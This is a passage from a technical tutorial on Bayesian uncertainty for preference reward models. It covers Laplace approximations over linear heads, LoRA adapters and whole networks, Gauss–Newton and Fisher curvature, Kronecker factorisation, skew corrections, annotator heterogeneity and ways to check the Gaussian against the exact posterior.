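Multiplying every error bar by β is the wrong correction if the error bars are too narrow only for unfamiliar responses. Suppose that λ = 1 and that the standard deviation for tables should be 2 instead of 1. Setting β = 2 would achieve this, but it would also double the standard deviation for the feature with 1,000 comparisons. Lowering λ to 0.25 doubles the standard deviation for tables and changes the other feature's by less than 1%.

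## Adapters and whole networks

A Gaussian over the linear head treats the embedding as known. If the language model computes the same embedding for two responses, the head gives them the same reward, and the error bar on the difference is zero. This holds even if one response contains a table and no annotator has ever judged a table. To capture uncertainty about the embedding, the posterior has to cover some of the weights that produce it, which makes the mode, the Hessian and the error bars harder to compute.

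### Two weights instead of one

Let the reward in the running example be r = abz, where z is still 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it. The feature's reward is then the product ab instead of the single weight θ. A LoRA adapter has the same form, because it leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds a product BA, in which A has only a few rows and B only a few columns. With λ = 1, the function to minimize is

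J(a, b) = −8 log σ(ab) − 2 log σ(−ab) + (a² + b²)/2.

J isn't convex. Its gradient is zero at a = b = 0, but the Hessian there has eigenvalues 4 and −2, so J curves downwards along the line a = b. It has two minima, at a = b = 0.92 and a = b = −0.92, and both give the feature a reward of 0.847. (The head alone gave 0.897. The penalty now acts on a and b separately, which shrinks their product by a different amount.)

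For any network, write tᵢ for the margin of comparison i, as a function of all the weights. Differentiating the loss twice gives

∇²J = Σᵢ wᵢ∇tᵢ∇tᵢᵀ − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)∇²tᵢ + λI.

For a linear head, ∇tᵢ is the feature difference dᵢ and ∇²tᵢ is zero, which leaves the exact Hessian from before. For other networks, the second sum can give the Hessian negative eigenvalues, which become negative variances when the Hessian is inverted. This cannot happen at an exact minimum, but training a large network rarely reaches one.

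### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the Fisher information

The usual remedy is to drop the second sum. The first sum is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix:

G = Σᵢ wᵢ∇tᵢ∇tᵢᵀ.

G's eigenvalues are never negative, and it needs only first derivatives, which backpropagation provides. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, discuss two conditions that would each make the dropped sum zero. The network could predict every label perfectly, which is unrealistic and would be a sign of overfitting, or it could be linear in its weights. They conclude that using G amounts to replacing the network with a linear model.

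In the two-weight example, G + λI has eigenvalues 4.56 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The true Hessian at the mode has eigenvalues 3.56 and 2 along the same directions. The approximation therefore overstates the curvature along (1, 1) and understates it along (1, −1).

For the Bradley–Terry likelihood, G equals the Fisher information. The Fisher information averages the outer product of the log-likelihood's gradient with itself, using labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. If the first response wins, which has probability p, the gradient is (1 − p)∇t. If it loses, the gradient is −p∇t. The average is

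p(1 − p)²∇t∇tᵀ + (1 − p)p²∇t∇tᵀ = p(1 − p)∇t∇tᵀ = w∇t∇tᵀ.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* leaves the logarithm out of its formula for the Fisher information. With two options, the printed formula gives w² instead of w. In the original running example, w is 0.206, so the formula would make the data's curvature about a fifth of its correct value.

A third matrix, the empirical Fisher, uses the observed labels instead of averaging over possible ones. It weights each comparison by (1 − p)², so surprising labels count more than expected ones. In the original running example, it gives a curvature from the data of 1.68 instead of the correct 2.06. If the feature wins all ten comparisons, the empirical Fisher gives 0.27 instead of 1.37. In image classification tests by Daxberger and colleagues, the empirical Fisher was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the Gauss–Newton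 matrix tended to do better on familiar ones. Understating the curvature widens the error bars, which may explain part of the empirical Fisher's advantage on unfamiliar inputs.

### Making the matrix small enough

G has one row and one column for each weight. Rank-8 adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 have about 6 million weights, so the full matrix would take nearly 300 terabytes in double precision.

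The diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight and ignores all correlations. In the earlier case where the responses with a worked example were also the long ones, the standard deviation was 0.65 for the sum of the two weights and 1.41 for their difference. The diagonal of that Hessian gives 0.83 for both, so you can't see from it that the data don't separate the two explanations. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, diagonal approximations didn't consistently improve calibration, and Daxberger and colleagues advise against them.

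The Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC) keeps some of the correlations between weights within a layer but treats different layers as independent. For one input, the gradient with respect to a layer's weight matrix is gaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient with respect to its output. The layer's block of the Fisher information is therefore the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. KFAC replaces this average with the Kronecker product of the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ, two small matrices that can be stored and inverted separately.

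The table counts the numbers to store for each approximation, ignoring symmetry.

| Weights covered | Number of weights | Full | Diagonal | Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on a 4,096-number embedding | 4,096 | 17 million | 4,096 | 17 million |
| Rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 65,536 | 34 million |
| The 4,096 × 4,096 matrix itself | 17 million | 281 trillion | 17 million | 34 million |

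KFAC saves no memory for the head of a reward model, because the head has a single output, which makes one of the two factors as large as the full matrix. For an adapter, the factors take up twice as much memory as the frozen matrix it modifies. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* therefore stores each large factor in a low-rank form. Its method adds each new vector to the current factor and keeps only the largest components. With ten components, the factors for one adapter take about 82,000 numbers to store.

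Discarding components removes curvature, so it can only widen the error bars relative to ordinary KFAC. It also makes the prior more important. One of the adapter's two matrices has 32,768 weights, but with ten components the data contribute curvature in at most 80 directions. In all other directions, the variance stays at its prior value, 1/λ.

KFAC has a further problem with comparisons when its factors are computed separately for each response, as in code for ordinary classifiers. The gradient of a margin is the difference between two responses' gradients, so anything the responses share cancels, but factors computed separately lose this cancellation. In the running example with a constant 1 in every embedding, the standard deviation of the constant's weight should stay at 1, but these factors would reduce it to 0.52. They would also increase the standard deviation of the margin between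 A and B from 0.57 to 0.67.

With few comparisons, one can avoid these approximations altogether. Let φ be the gradient of one response's reward with respect to the weights. With the Gauss–Newton matrix, the reward's variance can also be written as

(1/λ)(φᵀφ − kᵀ(K + λW⁻¹)⁻¹k),

where K contains the inner products between the comparisons' gradients ∇tᵢ, k contains the inner products of φ with each of them, and W is the diagonal matrix of the curvature weights. K has one row per comparison, however many weights there are. For 500 comparisons and 6 million adapter weights, the stored gradients take 12 GB in single precision, and K itself is tiny.

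Immer and colleagues used this form with a subset of 3,200 training images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it gave a calibration error of 0.017, compared with 0.066 for the trained network alone and 0.084 for the linearized Laplace approximation with Kronecker factors. They attribute the improvement to the full covariance. A project with a few hundred preference labels could use all of them instead of a subset.

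### Predicting with the linearized model

Given a Gaussian over the weights, the obvious way to get an error bar is to draw weights from it, run the network with each draw, and look at the spread of the rewards. The alternative is to replace the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights:

r(x, y; θ) ≈ r(x, y; θ_MAP) + φᵀ(θ − θ_MAP).

The gradient φ replaces the embedding z. The reward's mean is the trained network's score, its variance is φᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹φ, and the variance of a difference between two rewards uses φ − φ′ in place of φ. For a linear head, φ is z, so the approximation is exact.

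In the two-weight example, φ is (0.92, 0.92), and the linearized model gives the feature a reward of 0.85 ± 0.61. The next table compares this with sampling from the same Gaussian and with numerical integration of the exact posterior.

| Method | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linearized model | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Sampled weights in the original network | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Exact posterior | 0.75 | 0.67 |

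Sampling does badly because G comes from a linear model. If a rises by s and b falls by s, the linearized reward doesn't change, so G has no curvature in that direction and the Gaussian keeps the prior's full width there. But the actual product falls to 0.847 − s². Moving one standard deviation in that direction (s = 0.71) lowers the reward to 0.35. Many samples therefore fit the comparisons poorly and have low probability under the exact posterior.

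The same thing happens in real networks. On CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues' trained network was 80.9% accurate. Averaging predictions over sampled weights reduced this to 21.7%, while the linearized model with the same Gaussian reached 81.4%. But linearization didn't always improve on the trained network. On a small dataset of handwritten digits, the log loss was 0.094 for the trained network, 0.250 for the linearized model and 0.875 for sampling.

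The linearized model needs one backward pass through the network for each response it scores, because a reward model has only one output. A linearized classifier needs a backward pass for each possible answer.

### Laplace-LoRA

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* combined these pieces into Laplace-LoRA. The researchers trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of Llama 2's attention layers and on its output layer. They then froze all the weights, passed through the training data to compute the low-rank Kronecker factors, chose λ by marginal likelihood, and made predictions with the linearized model.

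Yang and colleagues transferred the method to reward models. They fine-tuned adapters on a 70-million-parameter language model with the Bradley–Terry loss and fitted the Gaussian afterwards. Each response then gets a mean, which is the score that the reward model gave before, and a variance. (Their results in best-of-n sampling come later.)

They also combine Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble. They average the n members' means and, treating the members as independent, divide the sum of their variances by n². With five members of equal variance, the ensemble's variance is a fifth of one member's. The independence assumption is doubtful because all the members learn from the same comparisons. If no comparison involves a table, training more members doesn't provide evidence about tables. The formula also ignores how much the members' means disagree, though measuring that disagreement is the usual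 reason for training an ensemble.

The center of the Gaussian is another weak point. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* uses a weight decay of zero in training, so the trained adapters aren't a mode of the posterior for the λ chosen later. The refitting procedure of Antorán and colleagues would correct this.

The original experiments also compared a Gaussian over all the adapters with one over only the output layer's adapter. On a small set of common-sense questions, the trained model had a calibration error of 31%. With λ chosen by marginal likelihood, the output-layer version reduced this to 23% and the full version to 2%. In a second experiment, which tuned λ on a held-out fifth of the data, the output-layer version reached 12% and the full version 8%. Much of the gap therefore seems to depend on how λ is chosen rather than on which layers the Gaussian covers. Daxberger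 and colleagues even found that, in image classifiers, a Gaussian over the last layer alone usually did better than one over all the weights.

### Newer Bayesian adapters

Later methods learn or choose the adapter's uncertainty without computing a Hessian. *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A during training, but only a single value for each entry of B. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to an adapter that has already been trained. It uses one noise strength, the largest that keeps the performance loss on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. ScalaBL (2025) places a short vector between A and B and learns a distribution over only that vector, which has eight entries for a rank-8 adapter.

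Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared these methods with Laplace-LoRA on language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on models that also process images. They rate the three newer methods as the most promising. Laplace-LoRA's results varied between datasets, and it needed far more memory than the others to make predictions, with a gap that grew with model size. This is consistent with the original paper's report of only 1–5% more memory, because that figure covers training and collecting the factors, not prediction, which requires the gradients.

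Laplace-LoRA also did worse than the other Bayesian methods in an active learning test that began with ten labelled examples and added ten at a time. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few examples give a poor estimate of the Hessian. Another possible cause is that their Gaussian is centered on adapters trained without a penalty. An adapter can easily fit a few dozen labels perfectly, and without a penalty its weights then keep growing. In the original running example, suppose the feature wins all ten comparisons and unpenalized training stops at θ = 10. The comparisons add almost no curvature there, so the approximation with λ = 1 gives 10 ± 1, whereas the Gaussian at the proper mode is 1.63 ± 0.65.

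In the benchmark, Bayesian adapters in general lost their advantage over ordinary training as the training set grew. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number tuned on held-out data, was often as well calibrated as the Bayesian methods. This second finding matters less for reward models, because dividing every reward by the same number never changes which response ranks first and doesn't show which rewards lack support. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* has a related drawback. It uses a single noise strength, which can't be small for features with thousands of comparisons and large for features with none. The benchmark didn't include reward models, so its ranking of the methods may not hold for them.

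### Head, adapters or whole network

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* restricts the Gaussian to the head's 512 or so weights. Cercola and colleagues prefer an exact Hessian for these weights to an approximate one for many more. They argue that the whole network's Hessian would take too long to compute, wouldn't fit in memory and might have negative eigenvalues. The program also has to recompute the Hessian as the dataset grows.

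The exact Hessian describes only the uncertainty that remains once the embedding is fixed. Adding a third weight c to the two-weight example shows what this leaves out. The embedding is now a if the response has the feature, plus c if it has a table, and the reward is b times the embedding. No comparison involves a table, so c is zero at the mode. A Gaussian over the head weight b alone keeps c at zero, so it gives a table a reward of 0 ± 0. A Gaussian over all three weights gives 0 ± 0.92, because c keeps its prior standard deviation of 1 and the reward's gradient with respect to c is b, which is 0.92.

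The second error bar is more sensible, but its size is partly accidental. It is proportional to b, and the model learned b from a different feature. If the comparisons had favoured that feature more strongly, the error bar for tables would have been wider.

| | Linear head | Adapters | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, for a 7-billion-parameter model | 4,096 | about 6 million | 7 billion |
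| Curvature | exact Hessian | Gauss–Newton, usually with low-rank Kronecker factors | Gauss–Newton, with Kronecker factors or a diagonal |
| Extra work per response | one triangular solve | a backward pass | a backward pass with far larger gradients |
| A feature missing from the embedding | error bar of zero | can widen the error bar | can widen the error bar |

Applying the Laplace approximation to every weight of a large reward model is hard to justify. The Kronecker factors alone contain at least twice as many numbers as the weight matrices they describe. The usual prior is also a poor fit because it is centered on zero, so it would pull the pretrained weights towards a network that can't process language. The laplace package for Python accepts a different prior mean, such as the pretrained weights. Adapters don't have this problem, since an adapter whose weights are all zero leaves the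 pretrained model unchanged.

For a frozen language model, the head is the natural choice. But if training also adjusted the embedding, a Gaussian over the head treats the embedding as fixed even though the same comparisons shaped it, so the error bars are likely to be too narrow. Adapters are then worth the extra work, especially when there are few enough comparisons to use the formula based on K.

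### What laplace-torch fits

The laplace-torch library has a setting for reward models, which its documentation demonstrates on a network with 501 weights. During training, the network takes both responses in a pair, scores each one separately, and returns the two rewards. The example trains the network with two-class cross-entropy loss, which for two rewards is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss.

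The user then creates the approximation with the likelihood set to "reward_modeling", fits it to the training pairs, and tunes the prior precision. During fitting, the library treats the model as a two-class classifier, so the curvature comes from the comparisons. During prediction, it treats the model as a regression model, taking one response at a time and returning a mean and a variance for that response's reward.

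The approximation in the example covers all the weights, but by default the library uses a Kronecker-factored approximation of the last layer. For a reward model, the full matrix for the last layer is better because it takes no more memory and preserves the cancellation between the two responses. The library's subnetwork option can cover a chosen subset of weights in several layers, but it supports only the full matrix and therefore suits a few thousand weights at most. *laplax* (2025) offers Laplace approximations for networks written in JAX, another machine learning framework.

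By default, laplace-torch returns the variances of single rewards, which have the drawbacks described earlier. For instance, the last layer of the example network includes a bias, a constant added to every reward, and with the full matrix this adds 1/λ to every variance. To compare two responses, one can use the library's option to return the joint covariance of several regression outputs. This option should work for a reward model too, because the library treats the model as a regression at this stage. For a last-layer approximation, one can also compute the variance of the difference in reward directly from the covariance matrix of the weights and the two embeddings.

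## What the Gaussian misses and how to check it

An error bar from the Laplace approximation can be wrong because the Gaussian differs from the exact posterior. More comparisons usually reduce this approximation error. The error bar can also be wrong because the exact posterior is a poor description of what people prefer, for instance when the embedding leaves something out or annotators don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. More comparisons don't remove this model error, and they narrow the error bar around the wrong value.

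### Two posteriors and their Gaussians

The table compares the Gaussian with the exact posterior, computed by numerical integration, for the running example and for the separable case with a weak prior.

| | 8 of 10, λ = 1: Gaussian | 8 of 10, λ = 1: exact | 10 of 10, λ = 0.01: Gaussian | 10 of 10, λ = 0.01: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the weight | 0.90 | 0.94 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.57 | 0.59 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
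| Probability that the weight is negative | 5.8% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 0.002% |
| Averaged preference probability | 69.8% | 70.6% | 88% | 99.0% |

With eight wins, the Gaussian is good enough for most purposes. Its 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 2.02, and the exact one from −0.17 to 2.14. The exact posterior is skewed towards larger weights because the loss flattens as the weight grows, so J rises more slowly above the mode than below it.

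With ten wins, the same skew makes the approximation poor. Well below zero, each decrease of 1 in θ adds nearly 10 to the loss. Above the mode, the loss is almost flat because only the weak penalty increases with θ. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it is far too wide below the mode and too narrow above it. At θ = 0, the exact density is 0.1% of its peak value, while the Gaussian's is 43%. The Gaussian therefore gives a 1 in 10 chance that annotators dislike a feature that won every comparison, while the exact posterior gives about 1 in 54,000.

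If 99.0% seems too high after only ten comparisons, the remedy is a better prior. The averaged probability of 88% may look more sensible, but only by accident. The prior with λ = 0.01 puts 77% of its probability on features that win more than 95% or fewer than 5% of their comparisons, so a few comparisons are enough for the exact posterior to favor an extreme preference. With a uniform prior on the preference probability, ten wins in ten would give 92% for the next comparison, and still only a 0.05% chance that annotators dislike the feature.

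The running example also contains a small surprise about averaging. Its mode satisfies 10σ(θ) + λθ = 8. The exact posterior satisfies the same equation on average,

10·E[σ(θ)] + λ·E[θ] = 8,

because the derivative of a density integrates to zero. With a mean of 0.942, the averaged probability must be 70.6%, less than half a point below the 71.0% at the mode. The Gaussian lowers it by more than a full point. MacKay's correction therefore goes in the right direction here but is nearly three times too large, since the Gaussian ignores the lean towards larger weights.

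The posterior over a linear head's weights has only one mode, so the Gaussian has no other modes to miss. The two-weight model had a second mode with both signs flipped, but ignoring it did no harm because both modes gave the same reward. In a trained network, other modes may give different rewards to unfamiliar responses, and a Gaussian centered on one mode doesn't capture those differences.

### Correcting for skew

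Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, derives a correction from the third derivatives of J. For a linear head, the corrected mean works out as

E[θ] ≈ θ_MAP + ½H⁻¹ Σᵢ wᵢ(2pᵢ − 1)sᵢ²dᵢ, where sᵢ² = dᵢᵀH⁻¹dᵢ.

Here sᵢ² is the posterior variance of the ith margin. Each comparison shifts the mean towards a larger margin of the same sign. A tie has no effect, because its loss is symmetric to this order, and a comparison whose margin is well determined has little. The calculation needs one triangular solve per comparison, so for 62,000 comparisons and 4,096 weights it takes about as long as computing H.

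In the running example, the formula gives 0.943 and the exact mean is 0.942. With ten wins and λ = 0.01, the formula gives 11.9, which is above the exact mean of 9.8 but closer to it than the mode is.

Katsevich also corrects the whole distribution, by multiplying the Gaussian density by 1 + S, where S is a cubic polynomial. In numerical tests on logistic regression, the corrected version gave more accurate probabilities and means than the plain Gaussian. In the running example, the correction lowers the probability of a negative weight from 5.8% to 4.4%; the exact value is 4.9%. But 1 + S can be negative, so the result may not be a proper distribution. With ten wins and λ = 0.01, the corrected "probability" of a negative weight is −25%, a clear sign that the expansion has broken down.

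The correction doesn't fix the Gaussian's error in width. S is equally large and opposite in sign on either side of the mode, so the average squared distance from the mode stays the same.

Other methods fit a different Gaussian from the start. Gaussian variational inference searches for the Gaussian with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. According to Katsevich's summary of the known error bounds, its mean is much more accurate than the Laplace mean and about as accurate as the skew-corrected one, but its covariance error is of the same order as Laplace's. Expectation propagation adjusts a Gaussian to match the posterior's estimated mean and variance instead of its peak and curvature. Kuss and Rasmussen preferred it to the Laplace approximation after comparing both with Monte Carlo sampling.

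No Gaussian can match the posterior in the separable case, though. Even one with the posterior's exact mean of 9.8 and standard deviation of 5.6 gives a 4% chance of a negative weight.

### How much data the approximation needs

The usual justification for the Laplace approximation is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Its classical form assumes that the model is correct and has a fixed number of weights. Under these assumptions, the posterior concentrates around the true weights and its shape approaches a Gaussian as the data grow. In the running example, the exact mean is 0.08 posterior standard deviations above the mode. With 800 wins in 1,000, the gap shrinks to 0.02.

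A reward model has thousands of weights, and the more weights it has, the more data the Gaussian approximation needs. The approximation's error can be measured by its total variation distance from the posterior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. Katsevich shows that for this distance to be small, the number of comparisons n must in general be much larger than k², where k is the number of weights. For logistic regression with a flat or Gaussian prior and feature vectors drawn independently from a Gaussian, the distance is, with high probability, at most a constant times k/√n. A partly numerical argument in the same paper indicates that the error really is of that size.

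With 62,000 comparisons, k/√n is 2.1 for 512 weights and 16 for 4,096. Since the total variation distance never exceeds 1, these bounds guarantee nothing. Reducing k/√n to 0.1 would take about 26 million comparisons for the smaller head and 1.7 billion for the larger one. The skew correction has an error of order (k/√n)², so its guarantee is also useful only when k/√n is small.

*How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, 2022) gives bounds of the same order that a developer can compute from the data without knowing the true weights. It also bounds the errors in the mean and covariance, which can be large even when the total variation distance is small. For example, moving 1% of the probability to a weight 1,000 units away changes the total variation distance by only 0.01 but the mean by 10. The bounds require a limit on the third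 derivatives of the log-posterior near its peak. This limit is often hard to find, but it is easy for a linear head because the second derivative of σ never exceeds 0.097 in absolute value.

The likelihood must also have a unique maximum, which is a harder condition to meet. This rules out separable comparisons and any embedding with a direction that the comparisons don't measure, such as a constant feature. Unmeasured directions can be set aside first, because the posterior along them is exactly the Gaussian prior and the approximation has no error there.

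A strong prior can help too. According to Kasprzak and colleagues, Spokoiny's *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022) bounds the error using an effective dimension instead of the number of weights, for models with a log-concave likelihood and a Gaussian prior. A linear head is such a model, and its effective dimension is MacKay's γ, the effective number of well-determined parameters. The bound is of order √(γ³/n), so with 62,000 comparisons it falls below 1 only if γ is under about 40. With a fixed prior, γ approaches the full number of weights as data accumulate.

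These results cover every event in the whole space of weights, so most error bars are more accurate than the results suggest. Suppose a head has 4,096 weights, each with its own ten comparisons, eight of them won, and λ = 1. For each weight separately, the Gaussian is as good as in the running example, where no probability is off by more than about two percentage points. But the mean is off by 0.08 standard deviations in each of 4,096 perpendicular directions. The total distance is √4096 × 0.08, or about 5 standard deviations, so the Gaussian and the exact posterior hardly overlap.

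The Gaussian still gives a good error bar for a comparison that depends on a few of these features. If one response has all 4,096 features and the other has none, the small errors add up, and the mean margin is off by 5 standard deviations. The Gaussian is least reliable for margins that combine many weakly determined weights in the direction the model already favours. A search for high rewards tends to produce such margins.

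### When the preference model is wrong

Kasprzak and colleagues' bounds hold even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. But they only bound the Gaussian's distance from the posterior, and the posterior itself may put high probability on the wrong rewards.

Suppose that annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time, perhaps because they attend to a different quality in each pair. No three rewards can reproduce this cycle. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. The margin between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the predicted probability that annotators choose A over B is 50%, give or take 1.3 points, although the true value is 80%. With ten times the data, the error bar would shrink by a factor of about three, but the prediction would stay at 50%.

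Biased labels are harder to notice because the model may fit them perfectly. If hurried annotators tend to pick the longer answer, the comparisons measure that habit precisely, so the weight for length gets a narrow error bar. Nothing in the data shows that the same people would have chosen differently with more time.

### Annotators who differ

The likelihood treats every comparison as independent, but in real datasets one person often labels many pairs, and people differ. Suppose ten annotators each judge 100 pairs. Eight always choose the response with a worked example and two never do. That gives 800 wins in 1,000 comparisons, so with λ = 1 the mode is 1.378 and the Laplace standard deviation is 0.079. This standard deviation is too small for predicting what other people prefer, because the data contain only ten opinions, each repeated 100 times.

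Statisticians correct for this with the sandwich covariance. New labels would change the gradient of the loss, and the mode would move by about H⁻¹ times that change. If S is the covariance of the gradient, the covariance of the mode is therefore

H⁻¹SH⁻¹.

When the model is correct and the labels are independent, S equals the data's part of H. Otherwise S has to be estimated from the data. The estimate is S = Σ_a g_a g_aᵀ, where the vector g_a is the sum of (1 − pᵢ)dᵢ over annotator a's comparisons.

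In the example, each of the eight annotators contributes a pull of 20.1 and each of the other two a pull of −79.9, so the sum of the squares, S, is about 16,000. With H = 161.8, the standard deviation is √16,000/161.8 = 0.78, ten times the Laplace value and close to what ten independent comparisons would give. Grouping by annotator is essential because treating each comparison as its own group gives S = 160 and a standard deviation of 0.078, about the same as the Laplace value.

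The sandwich needs one change before it suits a reward model. In a direction that no comparison measures, S is zero, so the formula gives a variance of zero exactly where the uncertainty should be greatest. Using

H⁻¹(S + λI)H⁻¹

avoids this. In an unmeasured direction it gives the prior variance, 1/λ, and when the model is right it reduces to H⁻¹. It still describes only the variation between the annotators in the sample. With very few annotators the estimate of S is rough, and a bias that all of them share has no effect on it.

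Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, put the differences between annotators into the model instead. They multiply the reward difference by a scale that depends on the annotator's characteristics, such as age or education:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(c(a) · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

The scale c(a) is called the annotator's rationality. An annotator with a large positive scale nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, one with a scale of zero guesses, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the response with the lower reward. The loss is convex in the reward weights when the scales are fixed, and convex in the scale parameters when the rewards are fixed, but it is not jointly convex. The algorithm therefore alternates between fitting the weights and fitting the scale parameters.

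Having to estimate the scales makes the rewards less certain. Write I_θθ and I_γγ for the Fisher information about the reward weights and the scale parameters, and I_θγ for the block that links them. The information left about the reward weights is

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ.

The subtracted term accounts for uncertainty about the scales. It is zero only if the two sets of parameters don't affect each other's estimates, and otherwise it widens the error bars.

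An example with one feature shows how much precision an unknown scale can remove. Two groups of annotators make five comparisons each, and the feature wins 80% of the time in both groups. The first group's scale is fixed at 1, and the second group's is unknown. The second group's labels then determine only the product of its scale and the reward, so the formula removes their entire contribution. Without a prior, the standard deviation of the reward rises from 0.79 with both scales known to 1.12, the same as if only the first group had made comparisons. The loss is smaller with several features, because the second group still provides evidence about the relative sizes of the weights.

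In simulations with three reward weights and two scale parameters, Liu, Lu and Sun found that their 95% intervals contained the true parameter 95.8% of the time with 200 comparisons and 95.2% with 600. The simulations drew labels from the assumed model, so they support the variance formula but can't test the assumption about annotators. That assumption is restrictive because a scale parameter can make one person more erratic than another, or reverse all of a person's preferences, but can't describe someone who shares the majority's taste for correct answers and dislikes the long answers it prefers.

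Another weakness is that their test for the difference between two rewards ignores the correlation between the rewards' errors, which arises because the same estimated weights score both answers. The test adds the two variances on the grounds that the answers come from different language models and are therefore independent.

### Familiar embeddings with wrong scores

A linear head can't tell apart two responses with the same embedding, even if one is right and the other wrong.

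Suppose the feature in the running example is 1 for any worked example, even one with an arithmetic mistake. After 800 wins in 1,000 comparisons, a response with a faulty worked example gets a reward of 1.378 ± 0.079 relative to a plain answer. If annotators who check the arithmetic choose the plain answer 90% of the time, the reward should be −2.2, which is 45 standard deviations lower. More comparisons with sound worked examples would narrow the error bar without correcting the estimate.

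Penalizing uncertainty doesn't help here and can do harm. Suppose another response has a sound worked example and also a table, a feature that no annotator has judged. With λ = 1, its reward is 1.378 ± 1.00. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.37 for this response and 1.30 for the one with the mistake, so the wrong answer ranks higher because its features are familiar. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both select for high scores, and with a penalty they also select for small error bars. Neither criterion screens out mistakes that the embedding can't represent.

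An ensemble of heads on the same frozen embedding has the same limitation, because every head receives the same input. A Gaussian over adapters can do better if the language model's activations for the two responses differ at some layer.

*RewardUQ* offers indirect evidence that the embedding matters a great deal. Its Bayesian head and its ensemble of heads both did much better on embeddings from a language model already tuned for reward modeling. On embeddings from the generic Qwen 3 models, they did worse than methods that also train the language model. The paper's ranking score combines accuracy with confidence, so the results don't show whether the generic embeddings led to worse scores, worse error bars, or both. However, neither method accounts for uncertainty in the embedding.

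### Checking the Gaussian against the posterior

The check that takes the least computation is to move away from the mode along an eigenvector of H and compare J with its quadratic approximation. The table shows this comparison at one and two standard deviations (s.d.) from the mode.

| Rise in J | 2 s.d. below | 1 s.d. below | 1 s.d. above | 2 s.d. above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
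| 8 of 10, λ = 1 | 2.16 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.77 |
| 10 of 10, λ = 0.01 | 28.2 | 2.37 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

The last row clearly shows that the Gaussian has failed. For a linear head, each plot takes a fraction of a second because every margin changes by a fixed amount per step. The program computes those amounts once and then only evaluates the logistic loss.

J is exactly a parabola along directions without data, so there is no need to plot it there. Plots are most useful along directions that have only a little data or mostly lopsided comparisons. To check the error bar on a particular margin, the best direction is H⁻¹(z − z′), which changes the margin by a given amount with the smallest drop in the Gaussian's density. Good plots don't rule out the accumulation of small errors described above, since each plot shows only one line through a space of thousands of dimensions.

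Reweighting samples from the Gaussian tests it in many directions at once. Each sampled weight vector θ gets an importance weight, which is the exact posterior density at θ divided by the Gaussian density, up to a constant. Averages that use these importance weights estimate averages over the exact posterior. If the weights are nearly equal, the Gaussian is accurate. The usual summary is the effective sample size, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. In the running example, it is typically about 98% of the number of draws.

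This check can fail without any sign of trouble. Far above the mode the loss grows only linearly, so the exact posterior falls off at the rate set by the prior, more slowly than the Gaussian. The importance weights therefore have infinite variance in any direction where the data's curvature exceeds λ. But this hardly matters in the running example, where a draw 4 standard deviations above the mode counts only 6 times as much as one at the mode. With ten wins and λ = 0.01, such a draw counts 374 times as much, and a thousand draws will probably contain none that far out, in which case the average misses much of the upper tail. Drawing from a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, makes this less likely.

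Reweighting fails completely with thousands of weights. With 4,096 weights and ten comparisons for each, an effective share of 98% per weight multiplies out to almost zero, even though each weight's error bar is fine.

Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't have this limitation. It moves through the space of weights in random steps, chosen so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of J to take long steps. Kasprzak and colleagues note that guarantees for it are lacking outside log-concave distributions, but the posterior of a linear head is log-concave. The Laplace approximation also makes sampling easier. If we write θ = θ_MAP + L⁻ᵀu, where L is the Cholesky factor of H, the distribution over u is close to a standard normal, which is easy to explore.

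For 62,000 comparisons and 4,096 weights, one gradient takes about a billion operations. Two thousand draws with ten gradients each would take a few minutes on the desktop computer assumed earlier, or longer if reading the data from memory slows the computation. As Katsevich points out, it can be hard to know when to stop sampling. Running several chains from different starting points and checking that they agree is a reasonable safeguard.

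The draws can replace the Gaussian. A thousand stored weight vectors take 33 megabytes, and scoring a response with all of them takes fewer operations than the triangular solve for its variance. For a linear head on a fixed dataset, the Laplace approximation is therefore mostly a convenience. It is most useful when labels keep arriving and the posterior must be updated often, or when the Gaussian covers adapters, because each sampler step would then require running the language model on the comparisons.

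### Checking the posterior against people

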